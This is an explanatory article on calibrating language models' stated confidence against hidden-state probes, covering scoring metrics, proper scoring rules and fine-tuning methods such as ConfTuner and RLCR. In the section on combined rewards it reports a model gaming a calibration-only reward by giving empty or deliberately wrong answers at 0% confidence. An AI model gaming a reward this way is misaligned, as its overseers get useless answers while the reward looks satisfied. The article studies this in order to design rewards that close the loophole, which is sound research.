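# Training language models to state confidence that matches their internal signals of correctness

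## What a model says about its confidence and what its hidden states show

Large language models answer factual questions in the same fluent prose whether the answer is right or wrong, so anyone who relies on the answers also needs to know how likely each one is to be correct. The easiest way to get an estimate is to ask the model, which then writes a probability beside its answer, such as "85%". This number is its *verbalized confidence*, or stated confidence. The other way is to examine the model's *hidden states*, the vectors of several thousand numbers that it produces at every layer of the network for every token of text (a word or a piece of one). A small classifier trained on these vectors can estimate whether the answer is right, and in most comparisons so far its estimate is better than the model's stated confidence. A line of research tries to close this gap by fine-tuning, which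 means training the model further, until its stated confidence is as good as the classifier's estimate.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the open-weight reasoning model Qwen3-14B which UK city was the first to be European City of Culture, in 1990. The right answer is Glasgow. The model settled on York, wrote that it was not entirely certain, and gave a stated confidence of 85. The classifier gave 66.5%, based on the hidden state just before the answer.

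York was the wrong answer, but both numbers were above 50%, with the classifier's the lower at 66.5%. One answer can't show which number was better, because answers rated at 66.5% should be wrong about a third of the time. Comparing the two requires many answers and a way to score the numbers against whether each answer was correct.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) traces the idea that a model could supply a usable confidence to two studies from 2022. Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own proposed answers were true, took the probability of the word "True" as the confidence, and found it fairly accurate for large models. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to express its uncertainty in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude could state their confidence without such fine-tuning. Their stated confidences usually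 matched their accuracy better than the probabilities estimated by sampling them repeatedly, and often halved the error. Those models are now several generations old, and the paper compared stated confidence with output probabilities, so it doesn't show how a classifier on the hidden states would have performed.

### How a probe works

The classifier in the York example is a *probe*. To build it, Xi and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B on about 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers, and had a second model mark each answer right or wrong. (In a human audit of 200 cases, the marking was wrong once.) For each answer they saved the hidden state at the last token before the answer begins, when the model has finished reasoning but has not yet committed itself in writing. This is a vector *h* of 5,120 numbers. The probe turns it into a probability:

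p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *w* is a list of 5,120 weights, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* so that *p* is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The language model stays unchanged. Xi and colleagues fitted a probe at each of the model's 40 layers, chose layer 24 using a separate set of validation questions, and then scored that probe on 1,000 new questions with ten sampled answers to each.

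The probe was trained on thousands of graded answers and the stated confidence was not, so some of the probe's advantage may come simply from that information about the model's past accuracy. A probe also picks up whatever in the hidden state correlates with correctness, which need not resemble a belief about the answer. Tran fitted a probe to the first answers of Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller relative of Qwen3-14B, froze it, and followed its output through the next turn of the conversation. The output rose both when the answer switched to the correct one and when it stayed wrong. On that model, the probe seemed to track whether an answer would persist more than whether it was true, although the pattern did not hold up on held-out questions for four other models.

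### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be correct. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact values.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. A score assigns 80% to five of them, four of which are right, and 40% to the other five, two of which are right.

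*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence (Xi and colleagues use ten bins of equal width), and the ECE is the average absolute difference between each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. In the example, 80% of the answers in the 80% bin are right and 40% of those in the 40% bin are right, so the ECE is zero.

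The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the lower score in 2, and the same score in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

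The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. At 80% confidence, the squared difference is 0.04 for a right answer and 0.64 for a wrong one. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.0, so the Brier score is 0.20.

Other ways of scoring the same ten answers show how the measures come apart:

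| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to five (four right), 40% to five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 95% and 75% to the same two groups | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 90% to all ten | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 60% to all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The second score ranks the answers in the same order as the first but inflates every number. The last one has a perfect ECE but is nearly useless, because it doesn't show which answers to double-check first. Tian and colleagues make the same point with a system that guesses at random on questions with two options and always states 50% confidence.

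The Brier score depends on both kinds of fault, and a standard identity separates them: Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is ECE with each bin's gap squared, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin is from the overall accuracy, so higher is better, and a confidence score that never varies has a resolution of zero. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The first confidence score in the table therefore has a Brier score of 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20, and the constant 90% has one of 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33.

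A result close to the last row has been observed in practice. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared stated and internal confidence in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that takes images as input. On clean images, the model was right 99% of the time and stated a nearly constant high confidence, so plots of confidence against accuracy looked the same for both signals. Measuring only calibration would therefore have revealed no problem with the stated confidence, but its AUROC was 0.49, compared with 0.92 for the internal confidence.

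### The gap before training

Xi and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on EntityQuestions and NQ-open before any fine-tuning. EntityQuestions consists of simple questions about named people, places and works, and NQ-open consists of questions that people typed into a search engine.

| Test questions (share answered correctly) | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
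| TriviaQA (73%) | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions (27%) | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open (44%) | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |

The probe was fitted only on TriviaQA questions, so the other two rows test it on unfamiliar material. It was as well calibrated on EntityQuestions as on TriviaQA. The calibration error of the stated confidence roughly tripled on EntityQuestions, because the model was right far less often but did not lower its stated confidence to match. Both signals did worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a fourth set so hard that the model answered only 7% of it correctly. The ECE there was 0.661 for stated confidence and 0.075 for the probe, and the probe's AUROC dropped to 0.704. The second model in the study, Ministral-3-8B, showed the same pattern. The probe beat stated confidence on ECE, AUROC and Brier score for both models on all four sets.

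These AUROC figures pool answers to many questions, which makes the probe look better at judging answers to the same question than it is. When Xi and colleagues compared only different answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC on Qwen3-14B fell to 0.650. They also used the probe to choose the best of 16 sampled answers to each TriviaQA question. It chose correctly for 77.8% of questions, compared with 76.8% for a majority vote, while at least one of the 16 answers was right for 86.0%. So the probe mostly separates questions the model can answer from questions it cannot. The 66.5% for York is probably best read as an estimate of how well the model answers questions of that kind, and as only weak evidence for York over Glasgow. The probe also gives some wrong answers high scores, averaging 0.67 on multiple-choice questions where the model picked the same wrong option however the options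 were ordered.

Smaller models can state nearly the same confidence for every answer. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. On average, the models stated 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, with shares ranging from 72% to 97% across models. Two of the seven never went below 50% in more than 500 answers. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and even this modest ranking depended on the small minority of answers below the ceiling. Hidden states in models of this size contain much more information about correctness. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) measured Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, before training it. The model put 97.7% of its answers at the ceiling, for an AUROC of 0.554. Probes reached between 0.619 and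 0.837 depending on the layer and token, with the best result in the middle of the network.

The saturation figures for the seven models come from one bare prompt that asked for a percentage, with compressed copies of the models and decoding that always takes the most probable token. Cacioli also tried a prompt with ten verbal categories, but under it most of the models got nearly all the trivia questions wrong. A richer prompt might spread the numbers out. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found that stated confidence depends heavily on how it is requested. They asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing, with points lost for a wrong answer. The three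 measures should have ranked the questions similarly, but their pairwise rank correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. Models chose to pass 27% of the time even when they had stated 90 or higher. Any figure for the size of the gap therefore depends on both the model and the way it was asked.

### A wrong scale and missing information

In the table of ten answers, the second and third scores are both overconfident. The second still ranks the answers as well as the first does, but the third does not rank them at all. Real models show both overconfidence and failure to rank answers, sometimes one without the other.

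The clearest case of stated confidence that is wrong only in its scale comes from forecasting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model built on Qwen3-8B and trained by reinforcement learning to predict news events. They took ten forecasts on each of 302 questions and compared the stated probabilities with those from a probe of the model's activations across its whole chain of reasoning. The two discriminated about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. Stated probabilities below 50% were about right, but those above 50% were too high. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true only 44% of the time.

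On these questions, the probe had no overall advantage over the stated number in ranking. Equal AUROCs do not strictly prove that the two scores contain the same information, since they could be right about different questions. The setting also favoured stated confidence, because the model had been trained for forecasting and was told in its prompt how the Brier score works and that it would determine the reward. The AUROC of the stated number fell to 0.587 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, which were outside the model's training set.

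Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison on two general-purpose models without special training in forecasting, and the stated number was worse than the probe on both AUROC and ECE. For GLM-4.5-Air, the AUROC was 0.691 stated and 0.783 from the probe, and the ECE was 0.255 and 0.102. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the AUROCs were 0.669 and 0.768, and the ECEs were 0.287 and 0.054. The probes read the reasoning that precedes the final answer, which sometimes already contains a draft answer or a probability. With those cases removed, the AUROC difference remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air (0.110, with a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.149), but for GLM-4.7-Flash it shrank to 0.055, and the interval included zero. Forecasting training may be what put the missing information into the stated number in the earlier comparison, but the contrast is only suggestive because the models come from different families.

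The opposite case, in which the scale is right but information is missing, appears once researchers correct the scale by hand. Ghosh and colleagues did this on 842 questions, using the five-label form of stated confidence. After the correction, the stated confidence and the probe had almost the same ECE (0.033 and 0.034), but the stated confidence had lower resolution (0.032, compared with 0.052 for the probe). The corrected confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%, much like the score that gives 60% to all ten answers. Their probe is a less direct comparison than the others here because they trained it to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, not whether they would be correct.

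This kind of correction is called rescaling. Researchers collect answers whose correctness is known, measure how often the model was right at each stated confidence, and replace the stated value with that frequency from then on. For the forecasting model, 93% would become 70% and 75% would become 44%. Isotonic regression, one common version, fits the best curve that never slopes downward; temperature scaling fits a smooth curve with a single adjustable setting. Both can correct a wrong scale, but they cannot add information because the stated number is their only input. Two answers given with 95% confidence must get the same new value, even if the hidden states behind them differ widely. The curve also never reverses the order of two answers, so it cannot improve the ranking. This leaves rescaling with almost no usable information from the saturated models, and Cacioli argues that no rescaling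 can recover distinctions the model never expressed.

Xi and colleagues tested how much rescaling improves Qwen3-14B's stated confidence. Isotonic regression, fitted on TriviaQA, cut the ECE on that dataset from 0.178 to 0.013, about the same as the probe's 0.015. On familiar questions, then, the entire calibration gap was a matter of scale, and the probe's training on graded answers is enough to explain it. The AUROC stayed at 0.825, well short of the probe's 0.948. The Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.128, against 0.081 for the probe. By that measure, rescaling closed slightly more than half of the gap, and the rest was information that the stated number did not contain.

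On the other three question sets, the same curve left an average ECE of 0.274. That is half the original 0.542, but the probe, also fitted only on TriviaQA, averaged about 0.06. The curve was fitted to how often answers with a given stated confidence, such as 95%, were correct when the model was right on 73% of questions. It was then applied where the model was right on about 26%. No single curve can correct both cases as long as the model keeps stating high confidence on questions it mostly gets wrong. The cause is again missing information rather than a wrong scale. Something in the hidden states distinguishes the harder questions, but too little of it reaches the number the model writes. The number has to come from a different source, which is why Xi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the probe's scores.

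## Theory: what each training target asks the model to say

A probe score is only one of several values that researchers can train a model to state. The value a training example holds up for comparison with the stated confidence is the *target*. Where the example writes the value out for the model to imitate, it is a *label*. Researchers have used five main targets:

- whether one particular answer was right
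- the share of the model's sampled answers to the question that are right (*empirical accuracy*)
- the share of sampled answers that match the one given (*sample agreement*)
- the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer
- the score of a probe

These values are close on many questions. When they differ, a model that learned its target perfectly would state a different number for each target, and some of those numbers would not equal its chance of being right.

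### Why squared error rewards the true probability

Grading an answer gives a 1 or a 0, and neither is a sensible confidence for an uncertain answer. Training on such outcomes can still teach probabilities if the penalty has the right shape. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and the model states a confidence *q*. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the average cost is

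0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

Stating 0.70 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.2725 for stating 0.95 and 0.25 for stating 0.50. The 0.21 is unavoidable because it comes from the uncertainty of the outcome. Stating any other number adds the square of its distance from 0.70. The same algebra works for any true probability *p*, with p(1 − p) as the unavoidable part.

A *proper scoring rule* is a penalty whose average is lowest when the stated confidence q equals the true probability of being right. The Brier score and log loss are both proper. Log loss is −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Absolute error is not proper. For an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right, its average is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. A model trained on absolute error would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

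### The same rule for a number written in tokens

A classifier outputs its probability directly. A language model has to write one, and what it computes is a probability for each token it might write next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the Brier score to this setting. At the point where the confidence belongs, their method takes the model's probabilities for the tokens 0 to 100, scales them to add up to 1, and computes the *tokenized Brier score*:

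loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)², summed over i = 0, 1, …, 100

Here qᵢ is the probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. According to the theorem, the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to the true chance that the answer is right.

The proof starts from the expected loss for writing i, which is (i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p), as before. The total loss is the average of these expected losses, weighted by the qᵢ, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the number with the smallest expected loss. With p = 0.7, a model that always writes 70 has an expected loss of 0.21. One that writes 60 half the time and 80 the other half has an expected loss of 0.22, although its numbers also average 70. The theorem also holds for coarser scales. On a scale from 0 to 9, a model with p = 0.7 should always write 6, which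 stands for 0.667.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has a different optimum because it raises the probability of whatever token the example contains, so a perfectly trained model reproduces the frequencies of the labels. If 70% of answers were right, and right answers were labeled 100 and wrong ones 0, a model that couldn't tell them apart would learn to write 100 seven times in ten and 0 three times in ten. Fine-tuning by imitation therefore needs labels that are already probabilities, which is the practical reason to compute empirical accuracy or fit a probe first. By contrast, ConfTuner needs only one graded answer per question.

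### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence at once, which opens a loophole. Under squared error alone, a model can give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state 0%, and pay nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, saw this happen: a model trained only on the calibration reward collapsed into empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a reward for being right:

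reward = y − (q − y)²

If the model states its true chance *p* of being correct, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². When *p* is 0.7, the average reward is 0.49. Stating 0.95 instead lowers it to 0.4275, and giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

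This result does not hold for log loss, even though log loss is also a proper scoring rule. Under log loss, an honest answer with a 0.5 chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer scores 0. An honest attempt scores higher only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. In general, the result holds only if, at any stated confidence p, the penalty when the answer is right exceeds the penalty when it is wrong by no more than the bonus for a right answer. Under squared error the excess is 1 − 2p, which is never more than the bonus of 1. Under log loss it grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough. This is why Damani and colleagues prefer a bounded penalty.

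One test of the difference between log loss and squared error used a toy task in which Qwen2.5-7B saw at most five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. Trained with log loss, the model almost always gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence and got nothing right, while with squared error it was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the log-loss version did not collapse in this way and was only slightly less accurate than the squared-error version. Log loss can therefore teach a model to give invalid answers at 0% confidence, but it does not necessarily do so on ordinary questions.

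Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward from a different starting point. They imagine users who each want an answer only if its confidence reaches some threshold *t*. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and declining to answer scores 2t − 1, so answering has the higher expected reward exactly when the chance of being right is above t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives 2qy − q², which is the RLCR reward written another way. In these terms, a model that overclaims by stating 0.95 when the truth is 0.70 gives answers to all the users with thresholds between those values, who would have been better off without one. If extreme thresholds count for more, the average becomes a form of log loss, which Wu and colleagues keep bounded by never letting the confidence get too close to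 0 or 1. The bound closes the loophole, and squared error is only the simplest way to get one.

### The chance of being right, given what?

Once the model has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so its objective probability of being correct is 1 or 0, as Damani and colleagues point out in a footnote. The "true probability" in these theorems can lie between 0 and 1 only for a predictor with limited information or computing power. It is then the share of right answers among all the cases that predictor cannot tell apart. The accuracy-based targets differ mainly in the information they assume the predictor has.

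The empirical accuracy target conditions confidence only on the question. Researchers sample several answers, grade them, and use the share that is correct as the label. A predictor that saw only the question would learn the same value from single graded answers under a proper scoring rule, because the grades average out to the accuracy, but sampling several answers makes each label less noisy. For a question the model gets right 70% of the time, the standard error is about 0.14 with ten samples and 0.06 with fifty. However, every answer to a question gets the same label. If seven of ten sampled answers to the European City of Culture question are Glasgow, which is correct, and three are York, both answers are labeled 70%.

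*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two kinds of target. Its label is λ times the question's accuracy plus (1 − λ) times the outcome of the individual answer, with λ = 0.5 by default, so Glasgow gets 85% and York 35%. These labels still average 70% across the ten answers, and the paper proves that the best single number for the question is therefore unchanged under any strictly proper scoring rule.

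The guarantee does not cover the fine-tuning step, because it assumes a scoring rule applied to the stated number and fine-tuning trains by imitation. Under imitation, a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best by writing 85 seven times in ten and 35 three times in ten, whichever answer it had given. Wang and colleagues also balance the training set so that every label value is equally common, which they acknowledge departs from the proposition's assumptions. They use fine-tuning only to prepare the model for reinforcement learning with a calibration reward, which could correct the mismatch.

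A probe's only input is the hidden state. It is trained on graded outcomes under log loss, so its best possible output is the share of right answers among cases with the same hidden state, which averages over any differences the state does not encode. Suppose the model answers one kind of question correctly 90% of the time and another, equally common kind 50% of the time, and the hidden states for the two are indistinguishable. The best probe gives 0.7 to both. Its average squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.17 for a predictor that could separate them. Xi and colleagues argue that empirical accuracy includes variation that the hidden state does not encode, but they found that probe labels nevertheless trained the better-calibrated model.

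A linear probe's second limit is that its output must follow an S-shaped curve. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show that this can cause miscalibration even with a proper loss and unlimited data. Their example has two equally common classes, which we can treat as wrong and right answers. A single measurement is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for wrong answers and between −1 and 3 for right ones, so every answer below −1 is wrong, every answer above 1 is right, and half of those in between are right. The fitted curve slopes through the middle region, where the true probability is always 50%, so most of the probabilities it gives there are incorrect. A constant 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but the sloping curve has a lower loss because it separates the two ends.

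The same paper gives a condition under which calibration follows. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rescaling of its outputs would lower a strictly proper loss. If only smooth rescalings are allowed, the calibration error is small if and only if the best rescaling would lower the loss only slightly. An untrained model's stated confidence can fail this test badly, which is why isotonic regression improved Qwen3-14B's stated confidence so much on TriviaQA. The probe of Xi and colleagues was already well calibrated on the same questions, so the limits of a linear curve did little harm there. The probe's good calibration was due to those particular hidden states and was not guaranteed by the training loss.

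### Targets that need no answer key

Sample agreement and answer-token probability both come from the model's own behaviour, regardless of what is true. Under sample agreement, a perfectly trained model would state how often it would give the same answer again, which is 70% for Glasgow and 30% for York in the example. That is calibrated only if answers the model repeats 70% of the time are right 70% of the time. In this example, agreement has an advantage over empirical accuracy because it gives the right answer, Glasgow, a higher number than the wrong one. If the model had answered York seven times and Glasgow three times, agreement would give the wrong answer the higher number.

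*Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) uses the probability of the answer tokens as its target. It trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses to bring the stated number closer to that probability, without using ground-truth accuracy. A perfectly trained model would report how likely it was to write those particular words, which can differ from its confidence in the claim. For example, "York" and "the city of York" are the same answer but split the probability between them. In models that reason before answering, Damani and colleagues found that token probabilities were inflated because the model had usually committed to an answer during its reasoning, before the probability was measured.

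Whether token probabilities match accuracy depends on the model's earlier training. Standard next-token training minimises log loss on the tokens. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so there is some reason to expect this training to produce calibrated probabilities. Consistent with this, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's confidence is well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning and less so after reinforcement learning or preference training. A model trained to state its token probabilities would reproduce any errors in them.

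### Ten identical wrong answers

The two targets differ most clearly when a model is consistently wrong. Suppose all ten sampled answers to a question are York, which is wrong. Empirical accuracy is 0 and sample agreement is 1, so training on accuracy teaches the model to state 0% confidence, while training on agreement teaches it to state 100%.

Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, argue that an accuracy of 0 hides a difference that matters. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times ("Stably Wrong") has a firm false belief, while one that gives ten different wrong answers ("Dispersed Wrong") is confused, and they think its confidence should be lower. They propose a target called CogConf, short for cognitive confidence. When none of the N sampled answers is right, it is

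CogConf = λ (1 − a)(1 − E / ln N)

where *a* is the share of samples in which the model declines to answer and *E* is the entropy of the wrong answers, after grouping those with the same meaning. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. It is 0 if they are all the same and ln 10 if there are ten different ones. With the default λ of 0.25 and ten samples, ten Yorks give 0.25 × 1 × 1, or 0.25. Ten different wrong cities give 0.25 × 1 × 0, or 0.

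When some answers are right, the formula starts from the empirical accuracy *A* and adds to it:

CogConf = A + λ (1 − A) E′ / ln N

Here *E′* is the entropy of all the other responses, including refusals. Seven responses of Glasgow and three of York give 0.70. Seven of Glasgow and three different wrong cities give 0.74, on the reasoning that scattered alternatives are weaker evidence against Glasgow than a single repeated one.

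| Target | Ten identical wrong answers | Ten different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of one answer | 0 | 0 |
| Empirical accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Sample agreement | 1 | 0.1 |
| CogConf (λ = 0.25) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Answer-token probability | Probably near 1 | Low, or high if the model committed to each answer while reasoning |
| Probe fitted to correctness | Accuracy of answers with similar hidden states | Accuracy of answers with similar hidden states |

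CogConf equals empirical accuracy when λ = 0, but at λ = 1 it would give ten identical wrong answers a confidence of 1. At the default setting, it stays close to accuracy and gives such answers at most 0.25. CogAlign, the training method built on CogConf, rewards the model for stating a number close to this value. The reward uses absolute distance, which is harmless here because the target for each question is a fixed number rather than a random outcome.

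"Match your accuracy" and "match your inner certainty" are therefore different instructions. They agree when the answers a model gives consistently are right and its wrong answers vary, but they conflict when the model is confidently wrong. Accuracy is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. Ten identical wrong answers are no better than ten different ones, and they are harder to catch because asking again gives the same reply. Of all its errors, a model reporting its inner certainty would state the most confidence in these. Even *From Sampling to Cognition* judges its results against correctness, using ECE and AUROC, so a model that followed CogConf perfectly would score worse whenever it stated 25% on a question it always gets wrong.

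The case for inner certainty as a target is that it requires only what the model could in principle report about itself. An accuracy target trains the model to state 0% on York even if the hidden states for that answer look just like those behind its correct answers. The model could learn to do this for its training questions by memorising them, but it would have no basis for doing so on a new question of the same kind. If the aim is *faithful confidence*, meaning stated confidence that matches the model's internal uncertainty, then stating 0% for an answer the model is internally certain of is a false report, even if it predicts the grade accurately.

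Probes are easy to misclassify because they take a model's hidden states as input, but researchers usually train them to predict whether an answer is correct. The resulting score is an accuracy target, not a measure of how certain the model is of its answer. Ghosh and colleagues trained a probe on the same kind of hidden states to predict disagreement among sampled answers, so its score was closer to a measure of inner certainty.

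### From the optimum to actual training

These results describe the best possible model under a given loss, but Wang and colleagues prove that training can be very slow to reach it. In reinforcement learning, the gradient towards or away from a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose a model writes 95 in 99% of cases and 70 in the other 1%, when the true chance is 0.7. Under squared error, the gradient towards 70 is about 0.0006. If the model wrote each number half the time, the gradient would be about 0.016, or 25 times as large. Models start out close to the first situation. In the three that Wang and colleagues sampled, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%. They also show that a model that never states a number within 0.2 of the true chance has an expected loss at least 0.04 above the unavoidable minimum.

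The tokenized Brier score has the same weakness. ConfTuner computes the loss over all 101 tokens, so it doesn't depend on the model sampling a rare one, but the derivative still has the token's current probability as a factor. Imitation does not have this problem. If the label is 70 and the model gives that token a probability of 1%, the push towards it is close to its maximum. This is a good reason to fine-tune on labels before reinforcement learning, or instead of it, despite the less convenient optimum.

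A sound reward can also fail for reasons that no one has derived. Before settling on stated confidence, Wu and colleagues tried putting the user's threshold *t* into the prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An ideal model would then answer only when its chance of being right exceeded *t*. Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to refuse more often, but its refusals hardly depended on the threshold, and it refused too much even when there was no penalty for wrong answers. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise from sampling a new threshold for every example. *ConfTuner* likewise warns that data quality, model architecture and the course of optimisation affect calibration in practice, whatever the scoring rule.

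The theorems also don't address how a model arrives at its number, because a scoring rule depends only on the number and the outcome. One model might reach a low loss by using the same features of its hidden states that a probe uses. Another might learn that it usually answers questions about minor cultural awards incorrectly and state 30% for all of them. If the two models stated the same numbers, they would have the same loss.

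## Experiments that train on outcomes and sampled answers

In the earliest of these experiments, from 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to read a question and its answer and state its confidence in the answer. Damani and colleagues describe the label as GPT-3's empirical accuracy. It was averaged over a group of similar questions, so easy and hard questions in the same group had the same label. Li and colleagues, who developed ConfTuner, object that the questions in a group are not equally hard. A model could also do well on such labels by recognising the type of question, without any sense of whether a particular answer was right. Later studies mostly use labels for single questions or single answers.

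### One graded answer per question

ConfTuner needs very little data. Li and colleagues had three models each answer 2,000 HotpotQA questions once and state their confidence, and used GPT-4o to check whether the answers were right. They then fine-tuned each model to lower the tokenized Brier score. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed. Training took about four minutes on four GPUs. They tested the models on HotpotQA and on four datasets not used in training: TriviaQA, GSM8K (school mathematics), StrategyQA (questions that need several unstated steps) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

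| Model, before → after ConfTuner | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, mean of other sets | AUROC, mean of other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

The three models improved in different ways. On HotpotQA, training mostly corrected the scale of Llama's stated confidence: its calibration error almost vanished, but its ranking of right answers above wrong ones improved only slightly. Ministral's confidence barely ranked its answers before training and ranked them best of the three afterwards, so training added new information to its stated confidence. Qwen remained badly overconfident on HotpotQA, where it was right only 29% of the time. All three models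 had the same loss function and the same theoretical optimum, but Qwen's training ended far from that optimum.

Calibration also depends on the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K instead, its ECE fell from 0.128 to 0.075 on GSM8K but rose from 0.041 to 0.231 on HotpotQA. Accuracy fell a little in several cases. For example, training Llama on HotpotQA lowered its accuracy from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA.

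RLCR also uses one grade per answer, but it trains the answer and the confidence together by reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions included both relevant paragraphs, a third included only one, and a third included neither. The model reasoned, answered, wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty and then stated a confidence. For comparison, they trained a second copy with a reward for correctness alone and tried several ways of getting a confidence from it, including a separate classifier (a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model) and a linear probe on the final layer.

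| Source of the confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, mean of six other sets | AUROC, mean of six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained on correctness alone, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same model, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| The same model, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
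| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's stated confidence was better than every alternative in the table, and its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, close to the 63.0% from training on correctness alone. It easily beat the probe, but the probe was weak because it read only the final layer. In Cacioli's measurements of Gemma 3 4B, the best signal came from the middle of the network.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only on correctness for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

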